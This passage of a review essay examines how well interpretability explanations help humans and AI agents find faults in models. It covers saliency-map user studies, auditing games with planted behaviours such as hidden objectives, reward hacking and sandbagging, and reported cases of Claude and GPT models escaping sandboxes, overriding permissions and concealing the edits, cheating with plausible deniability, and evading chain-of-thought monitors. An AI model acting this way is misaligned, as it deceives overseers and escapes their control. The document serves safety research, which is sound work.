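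Adding participants doesn't make up for having too few test cases. If ten listings happen to suit SHAP, a study with 10,000 people will show precisely how much SHAP helps with those ten, but not whether it helps with others. The large transparency study has the same weakness, since its conclusions about mistakes rest on three unusual apartments across all four experiments. The husky test used ten photographs and one classifier. Its p-value for naming the snow generalizes only to other participants shown the same pictures, so it isn't evidence that LIME would reveal a different fault in a different model.

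Much of the disagreement could come from the choice of faults and images. Researchers usually plant a handful of faults, choose a few dozen images, and report a margin of error that reflects only the number of participants. Two studies can each have a small margin of error and still conflict because they used different images.

### Plain examples, well arranged

Comparison with a placebo tests whether an explanation is better than nothing. But engineers can also find faults without explanations, most simply by looking through many inputs and seeing what the model does with them. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations with a well-designed version of this method.

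Their network distinguished two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which are made of blocks and differ in leg position. The researchers also added two spurious signals, so that Peekies were more often blue and had more cubic blocks. The background and the animal's posture carried no information. Participants had to say whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the network.

People in the comparison group saw 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's output from "very certain" of Peeky to "very certain" of Stretchy. A second group saw counterfactuals, series in which a picture gradually changes until the network gives the other answer. A third group saw concepts that a program had extracted from the network, with the matching image regions highlighted. In a preliminary study with 50 people, only 49 percent of the participants whose answers the researchers kept recognised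 from the sorted pictures that colour mattered, so there was room for improvement.

| Display | All five attributes right | Colour right | Background right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The first column gives the average share of correct answers. The difference between counterfactuals and sorted pictures was not significant (p = 0.44), and people with concepts did worse than chance. This column alone suggests that explanations didn't help.

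The other columns show a different result for counterfactuals. They raised the share of people who found the colour bias by 23 points, but also raised the share who wrongly blamed the background from 4 to 21 percent. Neither change is visible in the average. An engineer who can easily test a suspicion would probably accept the extra false alarms for a better chance of finding the fault. However, Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and both p-values were 0.033 after a correction for the number of tests, so another team should repeat them.

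The number of false alarms also depends on which features the researchers counted as relevant. Changing the background reversed the network's answer on 2.6 percent of pictures, and changing the shape of the blocks reversed it on 3.9 percent. The researchers counted shape as relevant and background as irrelevant because only shape shifted the output in a consistent direction. This rule is sensible, but participants who noticed that the background had some influence were not completely wrong.

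Exclusions also made the groups less alike. Each began with 80 people, and the researchers removed those whose written answers showed that they had misunderstood the task or copied and pasted. They removed 9 people from the sorted-pictures group, 18 from the counterfactuals group and 21 from the concepts group. If this removed the weakest participants from the groups with harder displays, those groups' scores are inflated, which makes the lack of an overall benefit from counterfactuals more convincing.

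The benefit of explanations is harder to show against a strong comparison group. Colin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM improved predictions about a husky classifier by about 20 points, but their control group studied only five unsorted pictures per round. If that group had seen 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's output, it might have worked out the role of the background without explanations. A paper that reports a benefit over a few unsorted examples therefore doesn't contradict one that reports no benefit over many sorted ones.

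### One set of answers, several verdicts

Whether a study finds that explanations help, harm or make no difference can depend on which outcome it measures. In the large transparency study, seeing the weights of a two-feature model made people better at predicting its output, made no difference to how closely they followed it on ordinary apartments, and made them worse at correcting its large mistakes.

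The husky study has a small example of the same thing. After seeing the explanations, 25 of the 27 participants mentioned the snow and 3 trusted the classifier, so at least one person did both and counts as a success on the first measure but a failure on the second. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people also judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so the researchers decided not to ask about fitness for use.

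Adebayo and colleagues did ask about it, on a scale from 1 to 5, in their 2020 and 2022 studies. Their negative conclusions depend on what counts as rejecting a model. The table shows whether the published medians for models with spurious signals meet three possible standards for rejection. In the 2022 study, the control group's median for the faulty model was 4, whether or not participants were warned.

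| Study and display | Median, sound model to faulty model | Faulty model rated below the sound one? | Faulty model rated below 3? | Faulty model rated below the control group's 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, gradient | 4 to 2 | Yes | Yes | No control group |
| 2020, SmoothGrad | 4 to 2 | Yes | Yes | No control group |
| 2020, Integrated Gradients | 3 to 3 | No | No | No control group |
| 2022 without warning, SmoothGrad | 4 to 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
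| 2022 without warning, TCAV | 4 to 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2022 without warning, influence functions | 3 to 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 2022 with warning, SmoothGrad | 4 to 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2022 with warning, TCAV | 3 to 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2022 with warning, influence functions | 3 to 3 | No | No | Yes |

Explanations succeed in six of the nine rows by the first standard and in three by the second. By the third, they succeed in all six rows that have a control group. The third standard is too generous, because an explanation that makes people suspicious of every model would pass it, as influence functions did when there was no warning.

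Adebayo and colleagues interpreted the same median rating differently in 2020 and 2022. In 2022 they wrote that participants given a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model, based on a median of 2. In 2020, two of the three methods also produced a median of 2 for the model with spurious backgrounds, but they wrote that participants did not convincingly reject it. The wide spread of ratings in 2020 was a reason for caution. Still, the 2022 results look more positive than the 2020 results partly because they were judged by a more lenient standard.

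Even if the asterisks in the 2022 results mark significance, they don't show that the warning cancelled SmoothGrad's benefit. A reader might conclude that it did, because only the result without a warning has an asterisk. But SmoothGrad's median for the faulty model was one point below the control group's both with and without a warning. To show that the warning had an effect, the researchers would have to test the two differences against each other, which is a separate calculation and needs many more people.

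Medians also summarize this kind of decision poorly. A median of 2 means that at least half the ratings were 1 or 2, but nearly half could have been 4 or 5. The share of people who would have stopped the model from going on sale would be more useful, as would the share who would have stopped a sound model.

In another common design, people choose between a sound model and a faulty one, as they did with the newsgroup classifiers in Ribeiro and colleagues' study. A tester who would rate the sound model 4 and the faulty one 3 succeeds in that design, but in a rating study the same tester has failed to reject a faulty model. The engineer with the knee X-rays has only one model, so a rating study is closer to her situation, and she could not decide what to do from a rating of 3.

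## Auditing experiments on language models with planted behaviours

Unlike the engineer with her X-ray model, an investigator can ask a language model about its own faults, but the answers may be false. Researchers test how well investigators cope with this by running auditing games. They train a language model to show some unwelcome behaviour, give it to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is, and check whether they find it. Some investigators have only black-box tools, which use the model's inputs and outputs. Others also have white-box tools, which read or change the model's internals and serve the same purpose as heat maps did for image classifiers.

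In most of these games the investigator is a language model, so they are a useful check on the human studies. If explanations failed in the human studies only because people misread pictures, a program that reads text should do better.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game with human players. The language model in the game had learned to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a program that grades replies during training, and a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Four teams investigated the language model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

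The three successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the replies. This is weak evidence that the extra access made the difference, because if access had not mattered and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams also used several methods, including sparse autoencoders (which split activations into features that people can name), searches of the training data, and attempts to provoke the behaviour. Because these teams had both the weights and the data, the game shows that interpretability can help an audit, but not that it was necessary for this one.

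Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, point out that auditing games with human players depend on who is available, and that nobody can replay a game after learning the answer. They also cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, so talking to a model may not reveal every kind of fault. Their experiment used a program instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one.

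### How AuditBench works

The 56 targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in some targets with sample conversations that showed it, and in others with documents that described it. They then trained the targets not to admit the behaviour, using a milder method for some and a stronger one for others. One target for each combination makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56.

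The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It worked as an agent, choosing for itself what to try next. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and another model checked whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every target and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

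The chat-only condition is the no-explanation control that both original dog experiments lacked. The game is otherwise lenient, because every target had a planted behaviour, the agent knew there was one to find, and it had ten guesses. A tool that raised false suspicions therefore did harm only if it wasted the agent's time.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success over all 56 targets |
|---|---|
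| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tools that use a helper, a second language model that writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time, runs them on the target and returns the results. Without the helper, these tools were no better than chat. The gap between the best black-box tools and the white-box ones may therefore be due as much to the helper as to the kind of access.

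In text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. On targets that had learned from documents, the tool succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs after the milder training and 82.6 percent after the stronger. The 58.0 percent is an average over four equal groups, so success on targets that had learned from conversations must have averaged only about 31 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool suits the format of the documents. A target trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour can apparently produce more of them, so much of this success depends on how the researchers planted the fault.

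### Where white-box tools helped and where they hurt

The five white-box tools were one based on sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. The logit lens translates activations from an intermediate layer directly into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering adds a fixed direction to the target model's activations while it writes. One direction came from comparing honest with dishonest replies, and the other from comparing replies that began like a confession with ordinary ones.

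| How the target learned the behaviour | Training not to admit it | Average success with white-box tools, against chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9%, against 40.2% |
| Conversations | Milder | Within a point of each other, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

Interpretability helped auditors on the first group of targets and harmed them on the last, so studies that each used only one of these groups would have reached opposite conclusions, both correct for the targets they used.

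The averages also combine very different tools. In the first group, honesty steering did 11 points worse than chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 percent, a gain of 11 points instead of 7. Over all targets, the agent did about 13 points worse with honesty steering, which probably accounts for most of the loss in the last two groups. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little in any group, and activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best.

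Sparse autoencoders did have one clear success, on one of the targets that express scepticism about regulating AI when a user brings up specific legislation. The chat-only agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and the agent with sparse autoencoders found it in 8. The tool returned features about AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then questioned the target about AI policy.

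If the tool had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. But the researchers picked this example from 280 possible comparisons (five white-box tools on 56 targets), so luck may have played some part. The tool also wasn't essential, because the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

No white-box tool helped the agent find another behaviour, in which the target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had the target write the user's side of a conversation, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different laboratories and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

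### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigation. They put a tool's output into a single prompt and had Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model that served as the agent, guess the behaviour. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

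One problem is that agents underuse good tools. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper. When the agent could choose the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

Tools can also mislead agents. One tool supplied summaries of conversations generated by Petri, an automated program that tests models in many scenarios. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as chat-only agents did, and half of them used their questions to test ideas taken from the summaries. Agents with the summaries identified a target's excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, against 60 of 64 with chat alone, but they more often found that a target gave in to users who were wrong (41 runs against 17). Honesty steering did harm by making targets admit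 to faults they didn't have.

The third reason is that checking evidence against a known answer is easier than working out the answer from the evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test results. Its sparse-autoencoder features referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the answer, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the summaries plainly described a target that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents mistook this for a tendency to please the user.

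The human studies contain close parallels to all three. Practitioners neglected saliency maps when a model was accurate, data scientists accepted whatever their charts showed, and dog-breed testers noticed odd maps without rejecting the model. Agents, like people, can therefore fail to benefit from a correct explanation. AuditBench also narrows down the cause. When Chen and colleagues compared a program with crowd workers, the program might have been better at reading the evidence. In AuditBench, the same model reads the evidence in both tests, so at least some of the loss must come from how the agent runs its investigation.

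Following the summaries looks more like automation bias than confirmation bias, because nothing suggests that the agents had an opinion about the target before reading them.

### Traces of how the fault got there

Planting a behaviour usually means narrow fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples that all concern the same thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this leaves marks which have little to do with the behaviour as users meet it. Investigators can look for them by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original:

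d = average over texts x of [h₁(x) − h₀(x)]

where h₀(x) stands for the original model's activations on a text x and h₁(x) for the fine-tuned model's. The texts needn't have anything to do with the planted behaviour. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles the relevant topic, d would be close to zero on unrelated texts. In fact, adding an enlarged copy of d to the activations while the model writes is often enough to reveal what the fine-tuning was about.

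Cardozo and colleagues saw something similar when their classifier detected a planted stripe from heat maps of pictures that didn't contain it. In both cases the fault shows up where it should have no effect. This helps the tester, but a fault that a model picked up gradually from billions of words may not show up there.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much these marks depend on the method of planting. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) They used seven methods to plant three harmless behaviours in two small language models. The behaviours were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that nearly all versions with a given behaviour showed it about equally often.

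The tools still did much better on some versions than on others, and the easiest method for one behaviour was often not the easiest for another. The researchers then trained fresh models on replies written by the original models. Activation oracles revealed the behaviour 41.1 percent of the time in the original models and 16.3 percent in the fresh ones, although the two sets behaved alike. This may be because the original models learned from unnatural text, while the fresh models learned from another model's ordinary writing.

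Minder and colleagues had found that mixing unrelated material into the training data makes the traces harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues did not find this consistently. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

Tools mostly worked better when they could compare the target with its original. The engineer has no earlier copy of her X-ray model without the fault, and the developer of a new language model may not have one either. Even with an original, a white-box tool isn't always worth using. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a method based on sparse autoencoders with an improved version of a simpler one, in which a language model describes how two models' behaviour differs. The simpler method did about as well and usually described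 the differences in more general terms.

These results point to another way a task can reveal the answer. In the image studies, the hint was in the instructions, the pictures or the model's errors. The training that creates a fault in a language model can also leave a hint in its activations. So two teams could plant the same behaviour at the same strength, test the same tool, and disagree about whether it works.

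### Biased medical models

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted the faults most like the hospital tag. They trained a language model to answer medical exam questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. By varying the training, they produced 163 models that clearly showed a bias.

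Wang and colleagues first checked what planting a behaviour does to the rest of a model. In 80 models that another team had released, planting had lowered the general quality of conversation to 85.7 percent of the original model's and made the models' written reasoning easy to tell apart from the original's. When Wang and colleagues retrained these models more gently, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage can hide a fault as well as expose it.

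An agent then investigated each of the 163 medical models three times and described the bias it suspected. Another model scored each description from 1 to 5. The agent began each investigation with ten of the medical model's answers to questions where the bias applied. This is the same help that a participant gets from a set of X-rays that all have tags.

All three white-box tools (steering towards honesty, sparse autoencoders and a relative of the logit lens) helped with the racial bias. On the age bias, steering lowered the average score by 0.21. Without white-box tools, the agent's success depended largely on whether the model mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in its stated reasoning (correlation 0.79). An auditor who can read about a model's bias in that reasoning has little need for white-box tools.

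### Behaviour that nobody planted

Sheshadri and colleagues found an accidental bug in AuditBench by examining the targets' outputs. They had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of investigations and found that some targets finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20.3 percent of the transcripts they sampled, almost always in targets with the stronger training against admitting their planted behaviours. They traced it to the training data, where about 11 percent of the examples had a user's message in place of the target's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The rate fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent on a test built around the worst-affected target.

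Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unplanned behaviour. A program ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, picked out surprising replies, and edited the prompts to find what had caused them. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B described a short function that returns numbers from 2 to 11 as returning 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the program renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

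The effect of each edit on the behaviour is known, so predictions can be checked against it. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it made the behaviour at least 50 percentage points more or less frequent, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15 points. The predictor, also a language model, read the conversation and the proposed edit and gave a probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could first use a white-box tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

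The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to an edit that matters than to one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for 1,294 edits on Gemma:

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
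| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. A better predictor or more tool calls would probably not make the tools useful, since the researchers had already tried several predictors, different numbers of calls, and an overnight search for better instructions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that current white-box tools give such agents no clear gains, but it appears to rely on this same experiment, so it isn't separate evidence.

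The tools' output affected the predictor's answers. The natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to answer that an edit wouldn't matter. Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that did matter and rose from 74 to 81 percent on those that didn't, a net loss of about two points over all 1,294 edits.

In one conversation, the natural-language autoencoder misled the predictor. A user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting in the description of an unrelated function. The autoencoder produced phrases about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

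The tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but they stated the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Image studies had a related problem, in that a heat map showed which part of a fox mattered but not what about that part mattered. Here, the descriptions mention many things, and the reader has to guess which of them had an effect.

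Karvonen and colleagues plausibly explain why the same kinds of tool had done better in auditing games. A planted behaviour often appears in the activations as something foreign, such as a secret word that occurs nowhere in the conversation, and an investigator only has to notice it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, among hundreds of other things that the activations also represent.

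They acknowledge that their test covers only questions that anyone who can run the model could answer by making the edit, just as the engineer can paste a tag onto a clean X-ray. A full investigation of one behaviour cost about $1.90. White-box tools would be more useful for questions that no edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised a test. Nobody knows the right answers in such cases, so failure on the checkable ones suggests but doesn't prove that the tools would fail there too. The test also excluded steering, because changing the activations is close to running the experiment itself.

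### What the auditor reads beforehand

An auditor's background reading can change the result of an audit even when the target stays the same. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Petri, in which one language model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays everyone in it except the target. The auditor knew which behaviour it was looking for, so the experiment measured how well it could bring that behaviour out.

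One of the behaviours was reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible programming task. Some auditors received nothing extra, while others received either a real codebase, to make their scenarios more realistic, or transcripts of the target taking an existing test for the same behaviour. A panel of three models scored each audit from 1 to 10, and the table shows averages over about 20 audits.

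| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

In the bottom row, the same model appears almost honest or thoroughly dishonest depending on what its auditor had read. The transcripts about the target came with the abstract of the paper that introduced the test, and when Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone, most of the increase remained. The auditor therefore benefited mainly from a description of how this kind of cheating works, and hardly at all from evidence about this particular target.

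The tool seemed useful because it contained a hint, which became clear only with a further control group. The size of the effect also depends on how the task is worded. When the team used another group's instructions for the same behaviour, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, but the codebase still lowered them for three of the four pairs. For the other two behaviours, giving in to bad suggestions and following harmful instructions, neither resource had a consistent effect.

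### Where the likeness to people ends

Small samples are a weaker explanation for disagreement here than in the human studies, but 896 runs provide less information than 896 participants would. The 16 runs on each target all use the same investigator, so they resemble one person making 16 attempts with no memory of the others. If half of the variation in success lies between targets and half between runs on the same target, 896 runs provide about as much information as 896 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.5), or 105, independent runs. Adding runs also would not increase the number of behaviours in AuditBench, which is only 14.

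Expertise is also hard to isolate in an agent, because replacing Haiku with a stronger model changes its knowledge of programming, medicine and interpretability all at once. None of these experiments compares a specialist with a novice on the same target, so they don't test whether a radiologist would get more out of an explanation than a lay person. The agents' failures may also not carry over to people. A helper program can make up for an agent's reluctance to use a tool, but a practitioner who sees no reason to open a saliency map may need persuading.

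The targets also differ from image classifiers. Unlike the husky classifier, every AuditBench target was trained not to admit its behaviour, and with the stronger version of that training, white-box tools hurt performance on average instead of helping. The comparison condition is also much harder to beat, because an agent without white-box tools can hold long conversations, change the scenario and try again, while a person without a heat map just sees some pictures and labels.

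In 2025, Bricken and colleagues gave autonomous agents the model from the four-team game, which provided one link between the two kinds of study. But the comparison covers only four human teams and one target, too few to establish how well an agent's success predicts a person's.

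## Auditing models that may exceed their auditors

Selvaraju and colleagues wrote in *Grad-CAM* (2016) that explanations should serve a different purpose at each stage of AI development. When a system is much weaker than people, as programs that answered questions about pictures were at the time, explanations should help researchers find its failures. When a system is about as good as people, as image classifiers were on familiar categories, explanations should give users the right amount of trust in it. When a system is much stronger, as in chess or Go, explanations should teach people to make better decisions.

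Auditing a very capable model means looking for errors in a model that may be better at the task than the auditor. Suppose a Go program plays a move that no professional would consider, and a heat map marks the stones that influenced it. A student assumes the move is good and uses the map to learn why. An auditor has to consider that the move may be a blunder, but the map looks the same either way, and the auditor may not play well enough to tell.

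Whether a model exceeds its auditors depends on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as far from able to substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic credits a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, with finishing a black-hole calculation that had been too laborious to complete in 2003.

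The experiments with planted behaviours provide little evidence about auditing a more capable model, because the investigator was usually the more capable one. In AuditBench, the targets were older than the agent, and in Karvonen and colleagues' test, the target was much smaller than the predictors. Researchers could test the harder case by giving the same target to progressively weaker investigators and measuring how quickly their success falls, with and without white-box tools.

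### Searching for a fault that nobody has named

In the blinded study of 2022, participants didn't know which fault to look for, but the researchers did. With a newly trained language model, nobody knows. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took without anyone intending them:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
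- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using URL-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

An auditor who listed suspicions beforehand might have included the first of these, but probably not the last. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. All four are things the models did, so an auditor could in principle find them in a record of the models' actions without examining activations.

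Automated investigators make this search much less work. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it the company's most comprehensive alignment test. But a person or a model still has to think of the scenarios. Anthropic has added some that imitate real incidents, which should catch repetitions of known faults, but a new kind of fault may need a scenario that nobody has written.

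A capable language model may also recognise when it is being tested, which an X-ray classifier can't do. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The suspicion complicates an otherwise encouraging result. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. These figures alone can't be used to tell whether Mythos 5.2 respects the boundary better or more often realises that somebody is watching. Awareness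 of being watched is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Opus 5.5 expressed less suspicion and did almost as well, at 3.3 percent.

### Checking an explanation without a planted answer

Researchers who plant a fault can mark an explanation right or wrong. Without a planted fault, they can often run an experiment, as when the engineer pastes a tag onto a clean X-ray. An experiment is much harder to design for a question like "Did the model know that it was breaking a rule?"

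Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an audit of early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, the model inserted code into a file to give itself permission for an edit it wasn't allowed to make. It then removed the evidence and called this tidying. Internal features that researchers had associated with "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time. An activation verbalizer, a tool that turns activations into sentences, described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection."

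The model's actions confirm that it broke the rule and removed the traces, but the evidence about what it knew is weaker. The features and the verbalizer agree, but both draw on the model's activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. The verbalizer might also have produced its phrase from the context, since anyone who read the code and the misleading comment would suspect concealment. Karvonen and colleagues found that such phrases can fit a conversation's topic and still mislead a reader about the cause.

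Internal evidence seems to have added more in another of Transformer's cases. The model came across the answer to a numerical task in a database it wasn't supposed to read and, instead of disclosing this, gave a confidence interval that was narrow but not suspiciously so. An auditor who read only the final answer would have had no reason to object, but the verbalizer described a strategy of cheating "while maintaining plausible deniability."

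These cases seem to have occurred only in earlier versions of the model. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. That conclusion is also about the model's motives, so it is as hard to check as the verbalizer's descriptions.

Researchers can get better evidence by changing a model's internal state and watching its behaviour. The technology site All Things How reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned evaluation in fewer than 1 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural audit. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation, deceptive behaviour rose by more than it had in earlier models.

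Here a behavioural test supported the internal finding, which someone reading only the transcripts would have missed. But suppressing a representation can have other effects too, as honesty steering did in AuditBench. A good control is to alter the activations by the same amount in a random direction. Suppose a model deceives in 2 percent of scenarios normally, 8 percent with the suppression, and 6 percent with the random change. Only 2 of the 6 added points would then be due to suppressing the model's representation of being tested.

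An automated investigator can run hundreds of such experiments, which helps when an experiment can answer the question. Otherwise, it gives people more explanations to read without a better way to tell which are true.

### Judging a strategy that the auditor doesn't understand

The engineer can reject a model that relies on a hospital tag because she knows that tags don't cause arthritis. But if the heat map marks a faint texture in the bone that no radiologist uses, the texture might be an artefact of one hospital's scanner or an early sign of disease that doctors have not yet noticed. Even if the map is perfectly faithful and she reads it correctly, she might not know whether to trust the model.

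She could wait to see which patients develop arthritis, or test the model on X-rays from another scanner. Auditors likewise don't need to fully understand a model's reasoning when they can reliably check its result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means writing it so that a program can check every step. Advice about a company's strategy or a country's policy can't be checked this way, and its consequences may take years to appear.

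Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of the 1,829 published software vulnerabilities on which Anthropic tested it. Auditors could score this test because people had already found the flaws. Help Net Security also reports that, according to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm said every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. If a model with this skill left a subtle flaw in a program, weaker models and human reviewers might miss it too.

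A stronger automated investigator could supply the missing knowledge. Before releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment assessment to review. According to All Things How, the review included three criticisms: the company had assembled the assessment under time pressure, questions about evaluation awareness remained open, and there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. These criticisms are sensible, and a reader can check them without being as capable as Mythos.

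Auditing is harder when people can't check the investigating model's verdict. They then have to trust the model, and they would need another audit to justify that trust. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz reports a related concern from the analyst Peter Wildeford, that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models did much of the work of evaluating Opus 4.6.

Models from one family may share blind spots. Suppose two investigators each miss 10 percent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault about 1 percent of the time. If half of each one's misses come from a shared weakness, both miss it about 5 percent of the time. Adding a second Claude model would then remove about half the misses instead of 90 percent. An investigator from another company might catch more of them, though companies train their models on much of the same public text.

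### Explanations that a model writes

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, is the easiest explanation of its behaviour to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this explanation has become less dependable. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes get past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

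These experiments measured what Astra can do when told to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

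The fall in flags would be more reassuring if the chain of thought had stayed equally informative. OpenAI's internal monitoring covers the chain of thought as well as the model's actions. If the flags in the simulation also depended on the chain of thought, some of the decrease could come from Astra writing less that looks incriminating. OpenAI could check this by counting the flags that a monitor raises from actions alone.

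Anthropic faces the same issue. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, the system card for Mythos 5.2 states that the model has stronger covert abilities than earlier Claude models in several evaluations, especially when its reasoning is hidden from oversight. Anthropic still regards the model's low absolute scores on new tests of covert action as evidence that the company would detect harmful actions in high-stakes situations.

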